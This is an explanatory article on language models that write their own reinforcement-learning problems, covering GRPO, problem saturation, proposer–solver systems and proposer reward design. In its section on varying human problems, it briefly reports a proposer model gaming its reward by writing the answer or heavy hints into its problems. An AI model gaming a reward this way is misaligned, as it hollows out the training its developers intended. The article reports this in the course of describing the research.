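# Self-generated training problems in reinforcement learning for language models: checking them before use, and how the training distribution drifts

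## Why models write their own training problems

Self-generated training problems are exercises that a language model writes for its own reinforcement learning, in place of exercises that people have collected. A procedure determines the right answer to each problem, and the model practises on it while a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Researchers have built such systems mainly for mathematics, programming and formal proof, where a computer can check answers with little computation. Most of the work on language models dates from 2025 and 2026, though the idea is older.

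### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs a set of problems and a *verifier*, which decides whether an answer is correct. The verifier may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a stored one, or run tests on a program. The model produces several complete attempts at each problem, which differ because it draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution. The verifier marks every attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the algorithm changes the model's weights to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less. RLVR does not need worked solutions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this separates it from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates reasoning that a human expert or a stronger model has produced.

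The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group instead. If $G$ attempts at one problem earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ is

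$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A positive advantage pushes the probability of that attempt up, a negative one pushes it down, and the magnitude sets how hard.

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and three are correct, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8 ≈ 0.484. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero, so the update depends entirely on comparing the correct attempts with the wrong ones.

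If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean of 0, and if all eight are right, every reward equals the mean of 1. In both cases, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, a step shown in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026). Every advantage is then exactly zero, so the rewards contribute no gradient.

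Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general rule. With $k$ correct attempts out of $G$, the update points from the average wrong attempt towards the average right one, and the factor multiplying that direction is √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation itself. For groups of eight:

| Correct attempts | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier on the update |
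|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ attempts all succeed or all fail, and so provides no learning signal, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight attempts, that is under 1% at $p = 0.5$, about 43% at $p = 0.9$ and about 92% at $p = 0.99$.

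### How a fixed problem set wears out

Training is meant to raise $p$, but as $p$ approaches 1 a problem provides less and less training signal, so a fixed problem set loses value as the model improves. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Composition-RL* by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the 12,000 problems of the MATH competition set, with eight attempts at each. The share of problems the model solved on every attempt rose from near zero to over half within 50 training steps, then settled at about 75%. By their count, that leaves roughly 3,000 useful problems. The number is probably somewhat lower, because at step 250 the model still failed every attempt on about 5% of problems, and these provide no signal either.

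Some of the waste is present from the start. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would provide no training signal on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

One common fix is dynamic sampling, introduced in *DAPO* (2025), which keeps drawing problems and discards those whose attempts are all right or all wrong until the batch is full of problems with mixed results. When it was added as the last of several changes to the training of a 32-billion-parameter model, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50. But dynamic sampling only selects from existing problems. As more of them produce all-right or all-wrong attempts, the trainer has to generate and discard more attempts, and it returns more often to the problems that remain. Repeating problems helps only up to a point. In *Understanding Diversity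 Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model went through the MATH training set 20 times. Its success on those problems kept rising, but its accuracy on held-out problems stopped improving early, and the later updates mostly reduced the variety of its correct solutions.

When an algorithm compares attempts only within one problem, a group of attempts that all receive the same reward has exactly zero advantage. Some algorithms instead compare each attempt with an average over many problems, so such a group can still receive a nonzero advantage. Even then, the expected update is zero for a problem the model always solves. As long as the baseline does not depend on the attempt itself, the expected update follows the gradient of the success probability, which is zero when that probability is 1.

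Xu and colleagues describe human-written problems as expensive to collect and clean. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) observe that methods that don't need stored answers move the bottleneck from labelling answers to finding good questions. Zhao and colleagues add a more speculative worry, that a system more capable than people might learn little from human-written tasks.

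The main alternative to writing new problems is making old ones useful again. Xu and colleagues chain two problems so that the answer to one sets a number in the other. On a subset of MATH test problems, this cut the share that one small model solved on every attempt from 81.5% to 41.4%. Training on a chained set the same size as the original raised the 4-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 accuracy from 23.3% to 27.3%. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) instead constructs wrong attempts at solved problems to contrast with the right ones. Its trainer identified 443 newly solved problems by step 80 and reused them in training, while accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 22.1% to 32.7%. That result is preliminary, but it weakens the claim that a model needs new problems once it has exhausted its old ones.

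Reusing solved problems helps less in the other case that gives no training signal, where the problem is so hard that every attempt fails and earns no reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by having a model write easier, related problems that lie between what it can do and what it cannot. This seems the stronger argument for generating problems, because a model can write them to fill gaps in the original collection.

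### The loop

Systems that generate their own problems differ a good deal in detail, but nearly all of them repeat five steps.

1. **Propose.** The *proposer*, a model or the role of a model that writes new training problems, produces a candidate, often with some earlier problems in its prompt as examples.
2. **Check.** The candidate meets a *gate*, the test that it must pass before it may enter the training pool. A gate may ask if a program runs, if a statement is well formed, or if the problem is of suitable difficulty.
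3. **Obtain an answer.** Running a program may supply one, or the model's own attempts may vote on it. In formal mathematics no stored answer is necessary, because a proof checker can judge any proof.
4. **Admit.** The problem joins the *pool*, the stored collection from which the trainer draws its batches.
5. **Train.** The *solver*, the model or role that attempts the problems, produces a group of answers. The verifier marks them and the algorithm updates the weights. In most systems the proposer also earns a reward, which depends on how the solver did.

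In *Absolute Zero*, one model both proposes and solves problems. To propose a problem, it writes a short Python program and an input. The system runs the program to check the problem and produce its answer. It rejects the program if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives a different output on a second run, and otherwise stores the output with it. In other systems, a check can come after the solver has tried the problem. This order is necessary when the check depends on the solver's *pass rate*, the share of its sampled attempts that the verifier marks correct.

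Artificial training data was common long before any of this. In the ordinary arrangement, as Chen and colleagues describe it, a strong "teacher" model produces examples before training begins, and the learner then trains on a static file. Xu and colleagues' chained problems fit that description too: a language model assembles them once, and the set stays fixed throughout the run. Written as mathematics, the trainer maximises the expected reward

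$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^*) \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(y, y^*)\,]$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y^*$ its correct answer, $y$ the model's answer, $\pi_\theta$ the model with weights $\theta$, and $D$ the distribution of problems. With a static file, $D$ does not depend on $\theta$. In the loop it does. The weights that an update has just changed may write the next problems. Even where the proposer is a separate model, the solver's new pass rates alter what the proposer earns, and so what it learns to write. Admitted problems also return as examples in later prompts.

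This dependence is the purpose of the design. When Bailey and colleagues froze their proposer and let only the solver learn, the solver soon learned all it could from the proposer's problems, much as it would have with a fixed set. The dependence also causes the difficulties. The five steps don't guarantee that the problems stay correct, varied or worth solving as the weights change. *Drift*, a change over training in the kinds, difficulty or correctness of the problems, can go in directions that nobody chose.

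### Earlier systems that posed their own problems

In the 1990s, Jürgen Schmidhuber built programs that invented questions. *POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a design from 1997–2002 in which two opposing modules propose experiments in the form of programs and bet on the outcomes. If one module accepts the other's bet, the system runs the program and the winner collects the loser's stake. A module therefore gains from a question only until its opponent learns the answer.

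PowerPlay searches for pairs of a new task and a modification to the solver. A pair counts only if the old solver fails at the task and the modified one succeeds while still solving every earlier task. Schmidhuber noted that because the search takes whatever is easiest to find and validate, a long run of easy tasks can, at least for a time, keep the system from learning hard ones. In *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments*, Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) later had neural networks generate the experiments, with a bias towards those that used the fewest resources and still had surprising outcomes.

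Language-model researchers usually cite the version called asymmetric self-play, from *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017). Two copies of an agent, Alice and Bob, share an environment such as a maze with doors and switches. Alice sets a task by performing it herself, and Bob must then undo what she did or, if the environment resets, repeat it. Bob's reward is $-\gamma t_B$ and Alice's is $\gamma \max(0, t_B - t_A)$, where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the times each takes and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. With $\gamma = 1$, a task that takes Alice 5 steps and Bob 12 gives Alice a reward of 7 and Bob a reward of −12. Alice gets more reward when Bob takes longer and less when she does, so her best policy is to find the simplest tasks that Bob cannot yet do. Because Alice has just performed the task, its feasibility needs little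 further checking, unlike that of a mathematics problem written by a model.

In one of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' small experiments, set in a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because she never set him a long journey. An Alice that learned kept lengthening the tasks. Another group judged this arrangement inherently unstable, but Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that the analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's behaviour that was unlikely in practice.

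*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) made difficulty an explicit condition for choosing training targets. Its agents, including a simulated four-legged robot, had to reach target positions. After each round, the system labelled every target by the agent's success rate and retrained a generator network to produce more targets like those with rates between 0.1 and 0.9. It also mixed in earlier targets so that the agent would not forget how to reach them. Results were much the same with any lower bound up to 0.25 and any upper bound of 0.75 or more.

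*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from reaching places and restoring states to proving mathematical statements. In its system, Minimo, a single language model starts with random weights and is given only the axioms of a domain such as arithmetic or group theory. The model writes conjectures and searches for their proofs. The system restricts the model to continuations that the formal language allows, so every completed conjecture is well formed, though it may well be false or too hard to prove. The system measures difficulty by how improbable the discovered proof was under the current model, and trains the model to write conjectures that are hard but still provable. When a search fails, the system treats what it did prove as if that had been the goal. Minimo got better at proving textbook theorems that were not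 in its training, though it worked in domains far smaller than the mathematics within a general language model's reach.

In May 2025, *Absolute Zero* applied the same division of labour to large pretrained models, using Python for the checking. Its "zero data" refers only to the reinforcement learning stage. The model had already been trained on a great deal of human text and code, and the only example problem the researchers gave it was a program that returns its own input. After training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model averaged 50.4 across code and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model of that size, trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems, averaged 48.6. The two started from different variants of Qwen2.5-7B with nearly equal averages, 40.2 and 39.8, but Zhao and colleagues found that the coding variant gained more from their method than the plain one, so part of the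 narrow lead may come from the starting model.

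## How a model generates new problems

The proposer's prompt largely determines what problems it generates. Some systems supply only a topic. Others add the model's earlier problems, a human-written problem or a document, and in one system the proposer tries out a set of software tools before writing problems. The model can build a problem from this added material, which in several systems also supplies the problem's answer.

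### A topic and nothing else

In Self-Questioning Language Models, the system's only input is a prompt that names a topic. For arithmetic, Chen and colleagues asked the model for a three-digit problem whose numbers "are not similar and appear unpredictable", and told it not to solve the problem. For algebra, they asked for three varied word problems and had the model select the last. For programming, they also asked for five test cases. The programming prompt includes random numbers to show the format, but no example problem, since one might bias the model.

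One model learned both to propose and to solve. Its sample arithmetic problems became more complicated within 20 training steps:

- Step 0: 563 + 247 − 189
- Step 10: 673 − 145 + 98 × 2 ÷ 7
- Step 20: 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111

The last expression equals about 235.7, but the solver's sample answer drops the fractional part and gives 235. Because a topic comes with no answer key, the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct for arithmetic and algebra problems. It would therefore reward this mistake if most attempts made it.

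A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. A coding model of the same size improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming problems from the Codeforces website. These figures are somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues took the best test score within 100 steps of each run and averaged three runs. A control model that they rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on equations, so learning the format may explain about 11 of the 16 points gained on equations, but only about 3.5 of the 16 gained on multiplication.

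Prompting the model for variety did not work well. Chen and colleagues had the model write 6,400 arithmetic problems before training, 16 at a time, with instructions to range from easy to hard. These problems were less varied than the ones the proposer wrote one at a time during training, and the solver learned less from them. The comparison changes two things at once, because the proposer was also learning from the solver's results as it wrote during training.

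### Its own past problems

*Absolute Zero* gives the proposer a sample of its earlier work. Each problem begins as a triplet: a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o = p(i)$. The system hides one part and asks the solver to recover it, which gives three types of task. Suppose the model writes this program:

```python
def f(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
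            total += n
    return total
```

The function adds up the even numbers in a list. The model also writes an input, [3, 4, 7, 10], and Python computes the output, 14.

To *predict the output*, which Zhao and colleagues call deduction, the solver gets the program and the list and must answer 14.

To *find an input* (abduction), the solver gets the program and the output 14. The system checks the solver's answer by running the program on it, so [14] and [4, 10] are also correct, not just the original list. In one recorded case, the solver tried several inputs by hand before finding one that worked, which was different from the proposer's.

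To *write the program* (induction), the solver gets examples of what the program does. The system draws a stored program, the proposer writes new inputs and a short description, and Python computes the outputs. The description might be "combine some of the numbers in a list", with these four pairs:

- [1, 2, 3] → 2
- [6, 6] → 12
- [5] → 0
- [−2, 8, 9] → 6

The solver gets the description and the first two input-output pairs. Its program must also produce the right outputs for the two pairs it has not seen, so a program that only looks up the visible answers fails. The description is included because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples.

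For the first two task types, the proposer's prompt contains several past triplets, drawn at random, and an instruction to write something different. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of this design one at a time, using the plain 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer prompted but not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
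| No past problems in the prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No program-writing tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Output prediction only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |
| Model before training | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |

Training on output prediction alone kept half of the seven-point gain. Removing past problems lowered the score as much as removing a task type. Zhao and colleagues suggest that past problems make the new ones more varied, though the ablation measures only the solver's scores. Nearly all the differences are in mathematics. The table gives one figure per version with no spread across runs, so the gap between 43.8 and 43.3 is weak evidence of a real difference.

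Training the proposer in *Absolute Zero* mattered least, adding 1.4 points. Even without this training, the proposer changed whenever the solver did, because it used the current solver's weights. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding by Bailey and colleagues that a frozen proposer soon stopped producing problems the solver could learn from.

### A human problem to vary

A human-written problem gives the proposer a subject and a level of difficulty, and it usually comes with an answer. *Beyond Pass@1* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SvS, a method meant to preserve that answer. The solver attempts a batch of human-written problems. When it solves one only occasionally, the system gives the model one of its correct solutions and asks it to write a problem that fits the solution. A correct solution should contain all the facts of the original problem, so the new problem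 should have the same answer even if its wording and structure are quite different. The solver then attempts the new problem, and the system marks its attempts against the original answer.

In the simplest version, the proposer earned a reward if the solver reached the original answer at least once. The model exploited this by writing heavy hints, or the answer itself, into the problem. Liang and colleagues therefore rewarded only variants with a moderate pass rate, which excludes variants that give away the answer and variants for which no attempt produces the original answer.

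They tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter model and a set of about 17,000 problems with integer answers. On AIME 2024, accuracy on a single attempt was 39.3%, against 28.8% after ordinary training on the human problems. Pass@32, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 32 attempts, was 70.8% against 52.5%. The model trained with SvS also had more practice, so Liang and colleagues compared it with other ways of spending the effort. These are averages over six hard test sets:

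| Training | Single attempt | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Human problems | 22.5 | 44.6 |
| Human problems, for longer | 24.6 | 46.3 |
| Extra attempts at the hard human problems | 21.7 | 50.9 |
| Variants of easier problems | 22.8 | 42.8 |
| Variants of hard problems (SvS) | 27.9 | 53.1 |

Extra attempts at the hard problems, without adding new ones, produced most of the rise in Pass@32 but slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy. Writing variants therefore helps most clearly with single-attempt accuracy. The variants had to be based on hard problems, since variants of easier ones had almost no effect.

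Problem variants that keep the original answers also keep the answer format. After training only on problems with integer answers, the SvS model scored 75.6% on MATH-500, which includes many other kinds of answers. Ordinary training had reached 87.0%. Adding 8,000 problems with less restricted answers raised the SvS model's score to 88.6%.

Keeping the answer also limits how far the mathematics can change. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (Yeo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lets the answer change and recomputes it. The method translates a human-written problem into code for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A language model edits the code, SymPy computes the new answer, and the language model turns the edited code back into a word problem. An automatic procedure uses the solver model's mistakes to revise the editing instructions and make the problems harder for that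 model. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini writes the problems and the solver is a separate model of 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, so the solver does not generate its own problems in the strict sense.

Editing the code gave much more varied results than editing the words. When GPT-5-mini edited a word problem about Liza buying butter for cookies, every variant was still about Liza and butter. Editing the code produced problems with new characters and settings. On a standard measure of text distance, where 0 means no difference, variants of the same problem were on average 0.37 apart with code and 0.07 with words.

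The fivefold increase in measured variety from editing code rather than words improved test scores by about two points in one setting and not at all in others. With the revised instructions and GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter solver averaged 54.7% across seven tests after training on edited code, 52.6% after training on edited words, and 51.4% after training on the human problems alone. With a plain instruction to modify the problem, edited words did better, at 53.3% against 52.6% for edited code. Edited words were also slightly ahead for the larger solver when PPO replaced GRPO.

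### Variants of one hard theorem

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. When an ordinary search fails to prove a theorem, AlphaProof generates variants of that theorem and keeps training on them in order to prove the original (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*).

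Gemini, Google's general language model, writes simpler versions of the theorem, generalisations, analogous statements, and lemmas, which are intermediate results that might help with the proof. Its prompts include examples from a set of 791 problem-variant pairs. A conventional program creates more variants by systematically changing the theorem's assumptions and conclusion. The system discards anything that is not valid Lean, then uses promising variants, such as those whose text closely resembles the original, as starting points for more. After up to 15 rounds, it has hundreds of thousands of distinct variants of a single theorem.

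Only AlphaProof's own 3-billion-parameter network then trains on the theorem and its variants, so Gemini does not learn which problems are hard for the network. A scheduler compensates by favouring problems that the network has rarely tried or solves only sometimes. False variants do no harm, because AlphaProof can disprove a statement instead of proving it, and Lean checks either result. Training on a theorem and its variants stops once AlphaProof proves the theorem.

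AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, with a search that averaged 12 hours per problem on one of Google's TPU chips. Training on variants raised this to 53.9% with 50 chip-days per problem and 58.3% with 500. These figures do not show how much of the gain came from the variants and how much from the extra computation, because 500 chip-days is a thousand times the computation of the 12-hour search. At the 2024 Olympiad, the method solved three of the five non-geometry problems after two to three days on each, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. With a separate system for geometry, the total was 28 points out of 42, equivalent to a silver medal.

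AlphaProof's general training also depended on machine-written problems. Another Gemini-based model translated about 1 million human-written problems into Lean, several times each, to make about 80 million formal statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still train on them by trying to prove or disprove them.

### Documents

A model can write questions from a document, which can supply both facts the model has not memorised and the answers. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer gets a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The same model, acting as solver, must answer without seeing the passage. Liu and colleagues argue that questions become simpler and more repetitive when both roles have the same information.

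They show what the proposer wrote from one passage about the scale of the solar system. At step 50, it asked for the diameter of the Moon, a number printed in the text. At step 480, it described an alien planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The question gave the sizes of both bodies and the distance to the moon, and asked for the distance to the star. Since the two must look the same size, the answer is

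$$374{,}000 \times \frac{1{,}391{,}000}{3{,}475} \approx 149.7 \text{ million km}$$

The closest of the four options is 149.6 million km. That is also the real distance from the Earth to the Sun, so a solver could choose it from memory without doing the calculation.

Liu and colleagues also tested a solver fixed at step 200 on questions from successively later versions of the proposer. The solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. The test does not show how much of this drop came from harder questions and how much from flawed questions or wrong reference answers.

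Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average over 11 tests from 35.8% to 44.9%. In a separate comparison, the model reached 43.9% when trained with documents and 40.7% when trained without them, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on documents. The choice of documents affected what the model learned. With only mathematical documents, it averaged 53.4% on mathematics and 29.8% on general reasoning, compared with 44.4% and 37.0% with only general documents.

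*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer a search engine so that it can find further documents and combine facts from several pages into a "multi-hop" question, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Yue and colleagues found that earlier methods, which they adapted for comparison, mostly produced questions that need a single fact. The solver can also search. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.6% across seven question-answering tests, almost the same as the 32.7% of Search-R1, a search system trained on human-written questions. It scored higher than Search-R1 on all three single-fact tests but lower on all four multi-hop tests, although multi-hop questions were the main purpose of the design.

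### Tools it has explored

An agent that books flights or handles returns works in an environment whose contents it cannot see in advance. A proposer that knows only the names of the tools may ask the agent to return an order that does not exist. In the system of Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, the proposer therefore uses the tools first, for example to look up customers and orders, and writes a task afterwards. Each task has four parts:

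- an instruction;
- a function that checks whether the agent has carried it out;
- an example solution;
- three examples of failure.

For a task about exchanging an item, the function might inspect the shop's database after the agent finishes. The example solution must pass this check, and all three failures must fail it.

Few proposed tasks pass all the checks. In a simulated online shop, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model proposed the tasks, 47.7% had a checking function that ran. Only 9.5% also had a solution that passed, and 5.2% also met the requirement for failure examples. The failure examples were necessary because some checking functions were so lenient that an agent could pass by doing nothing. Even the full set of checks missed instructions that left out necessary information, such as a request to return a recent order without specifying which one.

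The same Llama model then trained on 800 surviving tasks, and its average success rate across four environments rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. More than half of that gain came from web browsing, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. In flight booking, success rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. An earlier method, whose proposer reads the tools' documentation but does not try the tools, reached an average of 12.9%.

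Exploration does not explain that whole difference, because the earlier method also has no checking functions and relies on the model to judge its own success. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues removed the need for judging by having the smaller model imitate every demonstration from a larger one, successful or not. The tasks written after exploration then gave only slightly better results, at 32.2% against 30.1%. Reliable checking therefore probably accounts for much of the advantage in the first experiment.

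The proposer in this system never learns, and it writes all its tasks before training begins. In an environment built around calculations, more attempts at each task slightly reduced success on the test when there were 200 distinct tasks, but steadily increased it when there were 800.

### What company laboratories have disclosed

Meta researchers worked on SPICE, Dr. Zero and Self-Challenging Agents, and Microsoft researchers worked on SvS. The four papers report experiments on openly available models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They are not evidence that either company trains its commercial models on self-generated problems.

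According to Google DeepMind's account of AlphaProof, translating problems into Lean used more computation than the main reinforcement learning run. Translation took about 100,000 chip-days over the course of the project, and the main run took about 80,000.

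## Rewarding the proposer for useful problems

A proposer can be trained with a reward, as a solver is. It learns to write more problems like those that earned a high reward and fewer like the rest. Ideally, the reward would equal how much a problem improves the solver. Measuring this takes a lot of computation, so most systems instead reward difficulty, estimated from the solver's pass rate.

### Rewards for difficulty

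In *Absolute Zero*, the solver attempts each new problem several times. If $p$ is its pass rate, the proposer's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1 \\ 1 - p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, for example, the proposer earns 0.75. Zhao and colleagues also set a reward of −1 for output that breaks the required format or fails the validity checks, so an invalid problem earns less than a valid one that the solver never solves.

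Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, chose a different formula. Their proposer and solver are separate models that start with the same weights. The proposer writes mathematics problems, and no program computes the answers. Instead, the solver answers each problem ten times and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If $p$ is the share of answers that match it, the reward is

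$$r = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. The table compares the two formulas, leaving out the penalties.

| $p$ | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Variance $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(In R-Zero, $p$ cannot actually reach 0. Ten different answers give $p = 0.1$, because the answer that the system picks always matches itself.)

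The last column is the variance of the solver's reward, which is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Its square root is the multiplier on the GRPO update. Both formulas give a reward of 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1, where Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, prove that most existing training methods fail to learn. Between these values, R-Zero's reward rises and falls with the variance. Absolute Zero's reward instead jumps from 0 to almost 1 as soon as the solver succeeds at all, then falls steadily, so the hardest problems that the solver still solves earn the most. Under Absolute Zero, a problem with a pass rate of 0.1 earns nine times as much as one with a pass rate of 0.9, even though the variance is the same. With eight attempts, the maximum reward of 0.875 goes to a problem that the solver gets right exactly once, although Zhao and colleagues describe the favoured problems as moderately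 difficult.

Huang and colleagues justify their formula with a lower bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(S \,\|\, S^*) \ge \frac{p(1-p)}{2\beta^2}$$

Here $S$ is the current solver, $S^*$ is an optimal one and $\beta$ is a constant that controls how much randomness the optimal solver keeps. The left side measures how far apart the two solvers' answer distributions are, and the bound is highest at $p = 1/2$. But the bound is only a minimum, so the solver might have just as much to learn from a problem with $p = 0.1$, and the argument doesn't rule out preferring harder problems. Also, $p$ measures agreement in R-Zero, not correctness, so a problem on which all ten answers contain the same mistake has $p = 1$ and gets no reward.

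### Errors from a small number of attempts

The proposer's reward depends on a pass rate that is usually estimated from few attempts. *Survive or Collapse* (2026), which studies Absolute Zero-style training, uses eight attempts.

Suppose the solver's true pass rate on a problem is 1%. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is $1 - 0.99^8$, or about 8%. When the solver does succeed, it nearly always does so just once, which makes the estimated pass rate 12.5% and the reward 0.875 under Absolute Zero's formula. This almost impossible problem then earns more from one lucky attempt than a well-matched problem that the solver gets right half the time, which typically earns about 0.5.

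Over many problems, this luck averages out. If the true pass rate is $q$ and the solver makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward is

$$(1 - q) - (1 - q)^n$$

The first term is the average of one minus the estimate. The second removes the cases with no successes, which the first term counts as 1 but which earn 0. For eight attempts:

| True pass rate | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
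| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The expected reward peaks at a true pass rate of about 26%. Sampling error makes individual rewards unreliable, but it also makes the formula favour the hardest problems less strongly. With 32 attempts, the peak moves to about 11%, so more accurate estimates would push the proposer towards harder problems.

Even a perfect estimate of the pass rate would not measure what the solver learns. A solver that guesses at random on a four-option question has a pass rate of 25%, which would earn the proposer almost the highest expected reward. Bailey and colleagues partly address this weakness by multiplying a difficulty reward by a judge model's quality score. Two other methods try to estimate how much the solver learns.

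### Training a copy of the solver

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR that rewards the proposer for the solver's measured improvement. It needs a set of hard problems with known answers, which the proposer never sees. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes four sets of 64 problems, with answers.
2. For each set, a copy of the solver trains on the problems for ten steps. The system repeats this four times, because short training runs give noisy results.
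3. The system tests the solver on 64 of the hard problems before and after this training. The average gain in accuracy becomes the reward for every problem in the set.
4. The system discards the trained copies. If recent gains average more than one percentage point, however, it keeps a copy trained on the best set, and later rounds measure improvement from there.

In symbols, the reward for a set $X$ is

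$$R(X) = \text{Acc}(\theta'_X) - \text{Acc}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ are the solver's weights before training on the set and $\theta'_X$ are the weights afterwards. The measurement is coarse, since solving one more problem out of 64 already adds 1.6 points.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and competition problems that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. Sundaram and colleagues also trained proposers the same way but with a difficulty reward, which was $1 - p$, or zero if the solver never succeeded. They then trained fresh solvers on the hard problems together with 128 problems from each kind of proposer. The table gives the percentage of held-out hard problems that the solver solved at least once in 32 attempts. HARP, like MATH, is a collection of competition problems.

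| Training problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 |
| Plus problems from difficulty-rewarded proposers | 14.1 | 9.6 |
| Plus problems from SOAR proposers | 19.1 | 11.2 |
| Plus the MATH training set | 22.0 | 16.2 |

Even with four times as many attempts per problem, training on the hard MATH problems alone reached 12.4%, which did not close the gap.

SOAR's advantage over the difficulty reward is less certain than it appears from the averages. On MATH, the standard deviation was 7.5 points for the difficulty reward and 3.7 for SOAR. Sundaram and colleagues trained only three proposers with the difficulty reward, and one of them produced problems from which solvers learned little or nothing. On a third collection, OlympiadBench, SOAR proposers trained with hard MATH problems did no better than the difficulty-rewarded ones (9.0% against 9.1%), while SOAR proposers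 trained with hard HARP problems reached 11.1%.

SOAR's proposers achieved better results than the difficulty-rewarded proposers, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, rated fewer of their problems as having correct answers (36.5% against 55.5%). Sundaram and colleagues attribute the better results to variety. One measure of variety, the effective number of distinct ideas in 128 problems, was 35 for the untrained model, 32 to 35 for SOAR's proposers, and 11 for the difficulty-rewarded ones.

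The main drawback is the amount of compute required. Each SOAR run used 32 data-centre GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, to train a small model.

### Comparing gradients

*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces those trial training runs with a calculation. The calculation checks whether a training step on a new problem would move the solver's weights in the same direction as a step on *reference problems*, which represent the abilities the trainer wants to improve.

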